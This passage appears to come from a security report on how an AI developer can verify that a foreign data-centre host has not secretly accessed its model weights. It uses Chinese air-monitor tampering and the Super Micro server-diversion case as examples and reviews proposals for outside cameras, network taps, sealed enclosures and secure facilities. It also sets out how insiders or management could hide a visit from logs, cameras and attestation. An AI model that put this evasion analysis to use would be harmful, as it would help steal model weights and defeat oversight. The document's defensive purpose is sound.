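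The comparison with a data centre is closest when a government backs the host. An ordinary commercial host has no sanctions to bargain over and would lose customers if it openly withheld records. It could still, for example, refuse to release video until the developer paid a disputed bill. Unlike the agency, the developer can respond: it can stop sending decryption keys and eventually move to another host.

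### When China's air monitors reported directly

China's air-pollution figures provide something the Iranian case can't, a measurement of how much the records changed when the inspected party stopped handling them.

Chinese cities used to report their own air quality, and officials had targets for the number of "blue sky days". *Strategic Capture Of Monitors*, a set of 2026 slides on newer research, summarises work from 2014 that found signs of manipulation in the cities' figures, which bunched at the cut-off for a blue-sky day. Between 2013 and 2015 the government built a national network of about 1,500 automatic stations in 367 cities. The stations sent their readings straight to the national monitoring centre, so local officials could no longer edit them on the way.

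*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compares reported PM10, the concentration of airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across, just before and just after each station changed its monitoring. Stations switched on different days. Weather and traffic affect real pollution, but they are unlikely to make it jump on the exact day of the switch in one city after another. A jump in the reported figure is therefore probably due to the reporting.

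Across 654 such comparisons, reported PM10 rose immediately by 35% and stayed higher. If the automatic readings were right, the earlier figures had been about 26% below the true level.

Some of the jump could have an innocent cause, because a new instrument may read higher than an old one. In an earlier version of the paper, Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air. The link with dirtier air fits manipulation well, because officials in those cities had more to hide. The link with poverty is more ambiguous, since poorer cities may also have had worse instruments.

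Residents had apparently believed the false figures and protected themselves less as a result. After monitoring was automated, they searched online more often for face masks and air filters. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney's *Replication* puts the increase in mask searches at 200%.

This is good evidence that sending data directly to an outsider can change what the outsider learns. The 35% figure can't be applied to data centres, because nobody knows how often hosts edit their logs, and a city official under pressure to meet a target has a stronger motive to falsify data than most data-centre managers do.

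The method carries over better. Suppose a host hands over its badge log monthly and agrees to stream it from 1 June. If the log showed about 20 night-time entries a week through May and shows 27 from the first week of June, the developer should recheck the old logs. It would need several weeks of data from before and after the switch to rule out chance or a new maintenance schedule. A careful host could also prepare for the switch by cutting back on night visits or letting the reported numbers rise gradually beforehand.

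### Cotton in the samplers at Xi'an

Automatic reporting protected the data once the instrument had measured the air, but local officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an interfered before the measurement.

The station in Xi'an's Chang'an district was one of 13 national monitoring stations in the city. It sent hourly readings to the national centre. A contractor for the centre maintained the station, and local officials weren't supposed to enter without permission. In February 2016 the station moved to the roof of a university building. Li Sen, who worked for the district's environmental bureau, helped with the move, kept a key and memorised the password to the station's computer.

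Over the next month Li and his colleagues repeatedly went in and stuffed cotton into the sampler, the part that draws in air. The cotton caught particles before they reached the instrument, which accurately measured the filtered air and sent the result to Beijing. Any check on the transmission would have passed. The head of the bureau's district branch knew what they were doing and told Li to get the pollution figures down.

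On 5 March the national centre's staff noticed during a routine review that the station's readings were far too low. On 7 and 9 March, two of Li's colleagues went back and deleted the station's surveillance video. In 2017 a court in Xi'an sentenced five officials to prison terms of 15 to 22 months.

In some respects, this case resembles a data centre more closely than the Iranian one does. The central government owned the instrument, chose the contractor and received the data directly, roughly as a developer would with its own sealed sensors in a host's hall. The arrangement failed because someone on the inspected side had a key. The officials needed very little skill, and they deleted the video only when the instrument's data began to look suspicious. If the video had also been streaming to Beijing, deleting the local copy would not have removed the evidence.

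But the centre could spot tampering more easily than the developer can. Air at neighbouring stations should be similar, and winter pollution rarely falls to almost nothing for a few hours, so blocking the sampler produced readings that looked wrong. If someone covers a door sensor in Hall 2 at two in the morning, the log shows no activity, which is what the developer expects at that hour.

The court convicted the officials of damaging a computer information system, although they hadn't touched the software or changed a stored number. It reasoned that blocking the intake interfered with the system's collection of data. A developer can't count on a foreign court to read a contract that broadly. If the contract forbids the host only to "alter or delete records", the host could argue that hanging a cloth over a camera is allowed. The contract should therefore also forbid interfering with whatever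 the sensor measures.

Paying a contractor to maintain the sensors may not be enough either. The slides in *Strategic Capture Of Monitors* describe research finding that, after a later reform in China, collusive ties formed around the procurement of monitoring and under-reporting followed. A developer that hires a local firm to maintain its cameras should ask whether that firm also depends on the host for work.

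### Dummy servers and the audits they were meant to pass

The third case, the server diversion described earlier, directly concerns AI hardware but remains mostly an allegation. In March 2026, American prosecutors unsealed the indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. The U.S. Department of Justice says servers worth about $510 million were diverted to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

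The Southeast Asian buyer allegedly had to satisfy two different inspectors that the servers were still in its warehouses:

- In August 2025 Super Micro's own compliance staff carried out an audit. Prosecutors say that thousands of replicas stood in for the real servers. One of the accused, Ting-Wei Sun, allegedly supplied photographs and videos of the replicas to an auditor who was "off-site enjoying entertainment" at the buyer's expense, according to Scannell (2026), in *Co-founder of tech company charged*.
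- In December 2025 the US Commerce Department came to verify the shipments. Sun and a broker allegedly relabelled some of the same replicas for the visit. Sun also made false statements to a Commerce officer, according to the indictment as summarised in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

The first audit, if prosecutors are right, hardly tested the replicas at all, because the auditor accepted pictures taken by the party under inspection.

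The records on the inspectors' side may have been compromised too. As the buyer's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* reports the allegation that two of the accused, both senior in the company, worked to lift the holds and helped the buyer manage the auditors' access. Both had sales to protect, so a chip maker that relies on a host's records should keep the decision to accept those records away from the people who sell to that host.

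The Justice Department published stills from the surveillance video of the preparations, but it didn't say in its announcement who owned the cameras or when investigators obtained the footage. The buyer may have run the cameras and failed to control its own video, or a landlord may have run them, in which case the footage is an example of a useful record that the inspected party didn't hold.

### What Sun's guilty plea settles

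On 8 October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts: conspiracies to break export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States, and obstruction of justice. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that a judge will sentence him in September 2027. By pleading guilty, Sun admitted helping to divert the servers, which makes the general account much more believable. His plea doesn't establish every detail of the indictment or anyone else's guilt.

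Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges. His trial was due to start on 2 November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty*, but Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, says it has moved to March 2027. The new date comes from a minor outlet and may need confirming. The third man, Ruei-Tsang Chang, had not appeared in court by October.

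Super Micro itself is not a defendant. It said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that the alleged conduct broke its policies. Singapore is also investigating. According to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*, Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said on 13 November that the company had given only limited cooperation, which the company disputes.

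The alleged deception would be harder to carry out in a working data centre. Boxed servers in a warehouse are supposed to be switched off, so a replica looks much like a real server. Servers in a data centre should be drawing power and answering requests, which a replica can't do. Even in the warehouse, an inspector could have had someone plug in a few servers. If half of a large stock were replicas, five servers chosen at random would include at least one replica about 97% of the time.

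That test detects fake hardware but gives little evidence of who has been near the real hardware. A host that wanted to copy a developer's weights would leave every genuine server in place, correctly labelled and running, and pass the inspection.

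## Could a host hide one visit from every record at once?

A technician acting alone almost certainly couldn't hide a visit to a rack from every record. The host's management probably could, if it controlled all the sensors before the visit began. This would be harder if even one good sensor belonged to someone else, which is why several proposals for safer data centres put outsiders or their equipment in the building.

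### Forty minutes at rack 14

Suppose somebody enters Hall 2 at 02:14, opens rack 14, works on one of its servers and leaves at 02:54. The host doesn't want the developer in California to know.

The developer has negotiated better terms than most. The host owns the doors, cameras and servers, but the developer supplied a sealed signing device that streams the badge log, the audit log and the cameras' signed hashes to California. The video stays in the building. The developer requests an attestation report from every server every ten minutes, and a server that restarts must get its decryption key from the developer.

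A technician acting alone leaves evidence in several places. His card creates a log entry at 02:14, which reaches California within seconds, and a camera films him at the rack. If he switches the server off, it misses up to four attestation checks and requests its key when it restarts. The developer logs that request itself, so nobody in the building can edit the record. If the server stays on, the attestation reports will probably look normal.

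The technician's main protection is that the visit may seem routine. *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report on hardware safeguards for AI chips, cites Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 chips, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware. If each rack held 32 chips, the 466 interruptions would average nearly one per rack. The developer should therefore require the host to announce every visit and its purpose beforehand. An unannounced entry at 02:14 would then need explaining even if the technician had replaced a fan.

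An administrator working with a guard can do more, and may be able to edit the badge log and the audit log so that they agree, and remove the video. But they can't reach the copies in California, so they would have to keep the visit from being logged in the first place. That would probably leave a gap in the camera footage or missing heartbeats from a door controller. They would also have to hide what they did from their managers.

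Management can decide in advance what the sensors will report. If it does, the stream gives the developer an accurate copy of an incomplete log. Attestation doesn't help much, particularly if management has already stolen a key by tapping a server's memory. The remaining evidence may come from outside the company, such as a landlord's camera, a contractor's invoice or a guard who talks. Petrie and Aarne expect a company that cheats to involve only a few trusted employees, because of the risk of whistleblowers, but they also point out that dozens of people took part in Volkswagen's emissions fraud.

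A state that backs the host can cut off the stream and give a public reason for the outage. It can also order the guard not to talk. The developer keeps whatever arrived before the cutoff.

| Record | Technician alone | Administrator and guard | Management | Management and a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badge log in the building | Entry survives | Entry may disappear | Shows what management allows | As for management |
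| Video in the building | Survives until the recorder overwrites it | May go missing, leaving a gap | Shows what management allows | As for management |
| Audit log in the building | Shows a restart or a missing drive, if there was one | They may edit it | Shows what management allows | As for management |
| Attestation | Missed checks if the server goes off, otherwise normal | Same as for the technician | Normal reports, possibly forged | Normal reports, possibly forged, or none during an outage |
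| Stream to California | Full copy of the entries | Full copy, or a gap if they stop entries at the source | Shows the visit only if the sensors reported it | Silence, with an official excuse |

The developer's own record of missed checks and key requests is the best evidence against management in this example. But it shows a visit only if the visitor interrupts the server, so someone who opened the rack and left every machine running might not appear in it.

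### Four more logs or one outside camera?

Suppose the building has four records, each with a 50% chance of capturing the visit. If those chances are independent, the probability that all four miss it is 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or about 6%, which is fairly reassuring.

But one control room may run all four. The people in it can then hide the visit from every record with a single decision. If the probability that they do so is *q*, and the control room runs *n* records, the chance of the visit escaping is:

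*P* = *q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.5<sup>*n*</sup>

With *q* at 10%, the chance of escape rises from 6% to 16%. Doubling the number of records to eight brings it down only to about 10%, and no further records from the same control room can bring it below that. One additional record outside the control room does better:

| Records in the control room | Records outside it | Chance of escape if the control room is honest | If it hides the visit 10% of the time | If it always hides the visit |
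|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 6% | 16% | 100% |
| 8 | 0 | 0.4% | 10% | 100% |
| 4 | 1 | 3% | 8% | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 2% | 4% | 25% |

The last column describes dishonest management, where the number of records inside the control room makes no difference. The 50% figure is invented, and an outside camera isn't completely independent of the host, because it is in the host's building. But the comparison doesn't depend much on the exact numbers.

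The developer may not need near-certain detection. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), borrows a rule from cryptography for opponents who want to stay hidden. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. If copying the weights would earn the host $50 million and exposure would lose it $200 million in contracts, any chance of detection above 25% should deter it. A host backed by a government might lose very little from exposure, so the same chance of detection would deter it much less.

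Cankaya also relies heavily on random checks. If a fault affects a fraction *p* of the items, *n* random checks find at least one example with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. So 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 1% of items, however large the data centre is.

Watching randomly chosen hours of video suits a treaty inspector looking for a forbidden practice that goes on all year, but it is far less useful for catching one visit. A year has 8,760 hours, so an auditor who watched 300 random hours of video from rack 14 would have about a 3% chance of picking the hour of the visit. The developer needs a sensor that is always on and a way for the auditor to know which hour to watch.

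### Cameras that the host doesn't control

In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Aarne (2025) proposes a data centre that can prove its condition to outsiders. It would extend attestation from individual chips to the whole facility. Third parties could also access its tamper-evident cameras and verify its access controls.

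For the visit at 02:14, the camera would be the outside record in the table above, because someone unconnected to the host could view aisle C without asking the host for a clip. The verifiable access controls are harder to assess. They could make it difficult to edit a door event or secretly issue a card, but they wouldn't record someone who came in through a door without a reader.

The proposal assumes that the host will let outsiders see into its halls. For the full benefit, the third party would also have to choose the camera's view and hold its signing key, which Aarne doesn't discuss.

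Aarne describes the existing technology as a patchwork. Chips can already attest, and nuclear inspectors have used tamper-evident cameras for decades, but combining these tools still requires research and standards. Until someone defines verifiable access controls precisely, governments can't require them and companies can't easily write them into contracts. Aarne thinks the work makes commercial sense because it would make customers more willing to put their systems in data centres abroad.

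### Network taps, with guards beside them

Cankaya's design is for rival states that don't trust each other's chips. It records what crosses the network instead of asking the servers what they did. In outline:

1. An optical splitter copies the traffic entering and leaving a group of servers. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together, which either side can inspect with a microscope.
2. A tap computes hashes of the traffic. It is a simple device that nobody can reprogram.
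3. The hashes go to the host and to the outside verifier. The host keeps the traffic itself and recomputes the hashes, to check that the tap is sending nothing else.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The host has to supply the matching traffic to an isolated set of computers inside the building.
5. At least three computers examine it. The host trusts one, the verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the last. They release a result only if they agree.

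If the visitor to rack 14 sent the weights out over the monitored network, the verifier would have hashes of that traffic, and the host couldn't change that record afterwards. If the host switched off the tap, the verifier would notice that the hashes had stopped. To avoid this, the host would have to make somebody else's device produce believable false hashes. Cankaya admits that a host could practise on a replica in secret, but it would then have to get past every layer of the real system on the first attempt.

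The tap would record nothing if the visitor carried a drive out of the building. Cankaya therefore makes physical security a condition of the whole design. Cameras, sensors or vetted guards would continuously watch who enters and leaves and which devices they touch. They would also watch the cables to the taps and the outside of the building. Inspectors would check seals and optical parts only occasionally, at random.

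For a developer worried about theft of its weights, the guards probably matter more than the taps. Cankaya thinks engineers can realistically keep hidden radio or power-line signals below a few kilobits a second, but can't eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, a 300-gigabyte model would take about 76 years to leak, while somebody with a drive could take it home the same night.

Unlike a single control room, the taps provide independence. Cankaya wants each tap to consist of several small devices that come from different supply chains and check each other's hashes, so that one flaw or one corrupt manufacturer doesn't defeat them all.

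All this assumes that the servers have no other way to communicate and that the verifier knows about all of them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which describes such a tap, does not cover how to prevent undeclared computing, so unlisted servers are as much of a problem for the tap as for attestation.

The system doesn't exist yet. Ordinary network taps are common, and Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to monitor its exchange network in Frankfurt, but Cankaya knows of no commercial product that hashes traffic the way the design needs. Nobody has yet built the recommended filter, which removes hidden messages from network traffic, directly into a chip's logic. The draft also includes requests for help with more basic problems, such as how to install and power the taps securely.

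### Can a seal on the server catch the visitor?

A sealed enclosure would detect the visit at rack 14 itself, whichever door the visitor had used. In a report from a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEG, Petrie and Aarne propose placing a small processor next to the AI chip to monitor what the chip does. Outsiders could audit the processor, and an enclosure around both would ensure that nobody could interfere with either without being detected.

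The enclosure can be tamper-evident, like the nuclear inspectors' seals, or tamper-responsive. A tamper-responsive enclosure has sensors, such as a fine conducting mesh in its walls, and immediately deletes its keys or permanently disables the chip if they detect tampering. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off. Each chip could also send a regular "all OK" message, and someone would investigate any chip that stopped sending it.

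If the visitor opened the enclosure at 02:20, a broken seal or a missing message could expose the visit even if no door log showed it. If he left the enclosure closed, the seal would record nothing, but he would have been able to do much less.

Repairs are the practical difficulty. At the failure rate in Meta's training run, technicians would need to open some enclosures regularly, and each repair would give a dishonest host an excuse to get inside. Petrie and Aarne suggest installing spare chips in the enclosure so the group keeps working after a few fail. A larger enclosure is quicker to design but more likely to contain something broken. It also has to let out a lot of heat, up to 1,200 watts from a single recent chip, so air or coolant must pass through the walls.

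Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available now, although they can't estimate the cost per device. They are somewhat reassured that opening thousands of enclosures without anyone noticing would be very hard. That can also reassure an export-control agency, but not the developer, because stealing data might require opening only one enclosure, as Petrie and Aarne acknowledge.

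Smaller enclosures of this kind already exist for the devices that banks and others use to protect secret keys. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four devices from IBM and a company called Private Machines had the highest rating under the American standard, and nobody had publicly broken them. The enclosure for AI chips had not yet been built. They estimated that adapting existing tamper-evident methods would take two to ten person-years, and that the full system would cost $10 million to $100 million to develop. They wanted it ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks optimistic.

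Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, think that about $30 million over three years would produce a prototype good enough for industry to take over. They want public funding because no company has the right combination of skills, resources and incentives. That seems plausible, since the developer would benefit most from the enclosure, but the chip maker would have to redesign its product and the host would have to put up with the repairs.

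### A building designed around the weights

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes building new data centres rather than adding monitors to existing ones. They would run trained models and protect them from the most capable states, which is the highest security level on RAND's scale. The design has strictly separated systems, links that carry data in only one direction, and components simple enough for engineers to verify mathematically. The software would not change, and physical access would be restricted.

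In such a building, fewer people could reach rack 14 at 02:14, and they would have fewer legitimate reasons to go there. A one-way link could also send records out without giving anyone a route in.

But restricted access protects the developer only from people the operator keeps out. If the host runs the building, its management could authorise the visit. The design is therefore most useful to a developer that runs the site itself or picks a company it trusts to do so. Either option means replacing the host, and the developer may be using a foreign host because it can't do that.

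RAND says that engineers could build these facilities today with proven technology, but it recommends starting with detailed design and prototypes. It doesn't present them as a replacement for ordinary data centres. Their limited connections and fixed software suit national security, emergency response and pilot projects better than a commercial service that its developer updates every few weeks.

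| Proposal | What it could add for the 02:14 visit | What it assumes | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside cameras and verifiable access controls (Aarne) | Film of the visitor that the host can't withhold | The host admits outside observers, and they can see every route | Parts exist; no common standard |
| Network taps and guards (Cankaya) | Hashes of anything sent over the network; a guard's record of the visitor | No hidden links or undeclared machines | Working draft; some parts unbuilt |
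| Sealed enclosures (Petrie and Aarne) | A broken seal or a missing message | Repairs are rare or well supervised | Smaller devices exist; AI version planned |
| Secure inference data centres (RAND) | Fewer people able to make the visit | The developer trusts the operator | Ready for detailed design, according to RAND |

A developer negotiating now could realistically ask for its own camera in a colocation building and perhaps an outside guard. It would have to wait for the rest or pay to have it developed.

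### What would it cost?

A host can fairly ask who pays for a second set of cameras, taps and guards. Cankaya thinks monitoring must cost less than 10% of the hardware it covers, and ideally less than 1%, to be politically and commercially acceptable. Petrie and Aarne's rough limits are 1% to 2% ordinarily, 5% if regulations demand it and 20% with strong high-level support. For a $1 billion cluster, 1% would be $10 million.

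These are targets rather than prices, so they don't show that anyone can meet them. The better reply is that the developer can start with the cheapest independent record. In the invented example, adding one outside camera made a visit harder to hide than adding four more logs from the control room did. The number of random checks needed to catch a given rate of cheating doesn't rise with the size of the site, so checking should be relatively cheap for a large cluster.

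Guards don't become cheaper in the same way. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs. For a developer with a single rack, that could easily cost more than the electronics.

### Would outsiders learn the host's secrets?

A host may also object that outside monitors would expose its customers and trade secrets. Cankaya answers that only hashes and an agreed result leave the building, and that the host can check every outgoing message. Ammann and Dalrymple give a similar answer for enclosures, where the chip's own monitor would check a claim on the spot and reveal only whether it was true.

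These are good answers where the evidence is data, but a dishonest verifier could make its device fail on purpose and reveal one bit of information each time. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree on a limit for such failures.

Hashing works less well for camera footage, because nobody can recognise a visitor from a hash. The host and the developer could point the camera only at the developer's racks, or let a third party watch the footage inside the building and report what it shows. The second option protects other tenants better, but the developer would have to trust one more person.

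### Who watches the guards?

A host could bribe an outside guard, and a manufacturer could have left a backdoor in a camera. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state that helps design an enclosure could add a subtle weakness that only that state knows how to exploit.

Cankaya proposes mixing the people as well as the devices, with an inspection team of people from different backgrounds who watch each other. This is mainly meant to protect the host from dishonest inspectors, but it should also help protect against a dishonest host. If each of two guards has a 10% chance of taking a bribe and they decide independently, both will take it 1% of the time. If the same local agency employs both and its owner takes the bribe, the second guard adds almost no protection.

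This makes a conspiracy larger and riskier but doesn't rule it out. It works best against a company, which has to limit how many people know. According to Petrie and Aarne, a state might assign hundreds of specialists to a covert operation. The state may also have a simpler way to influence foreign guards, because it issues their visas.
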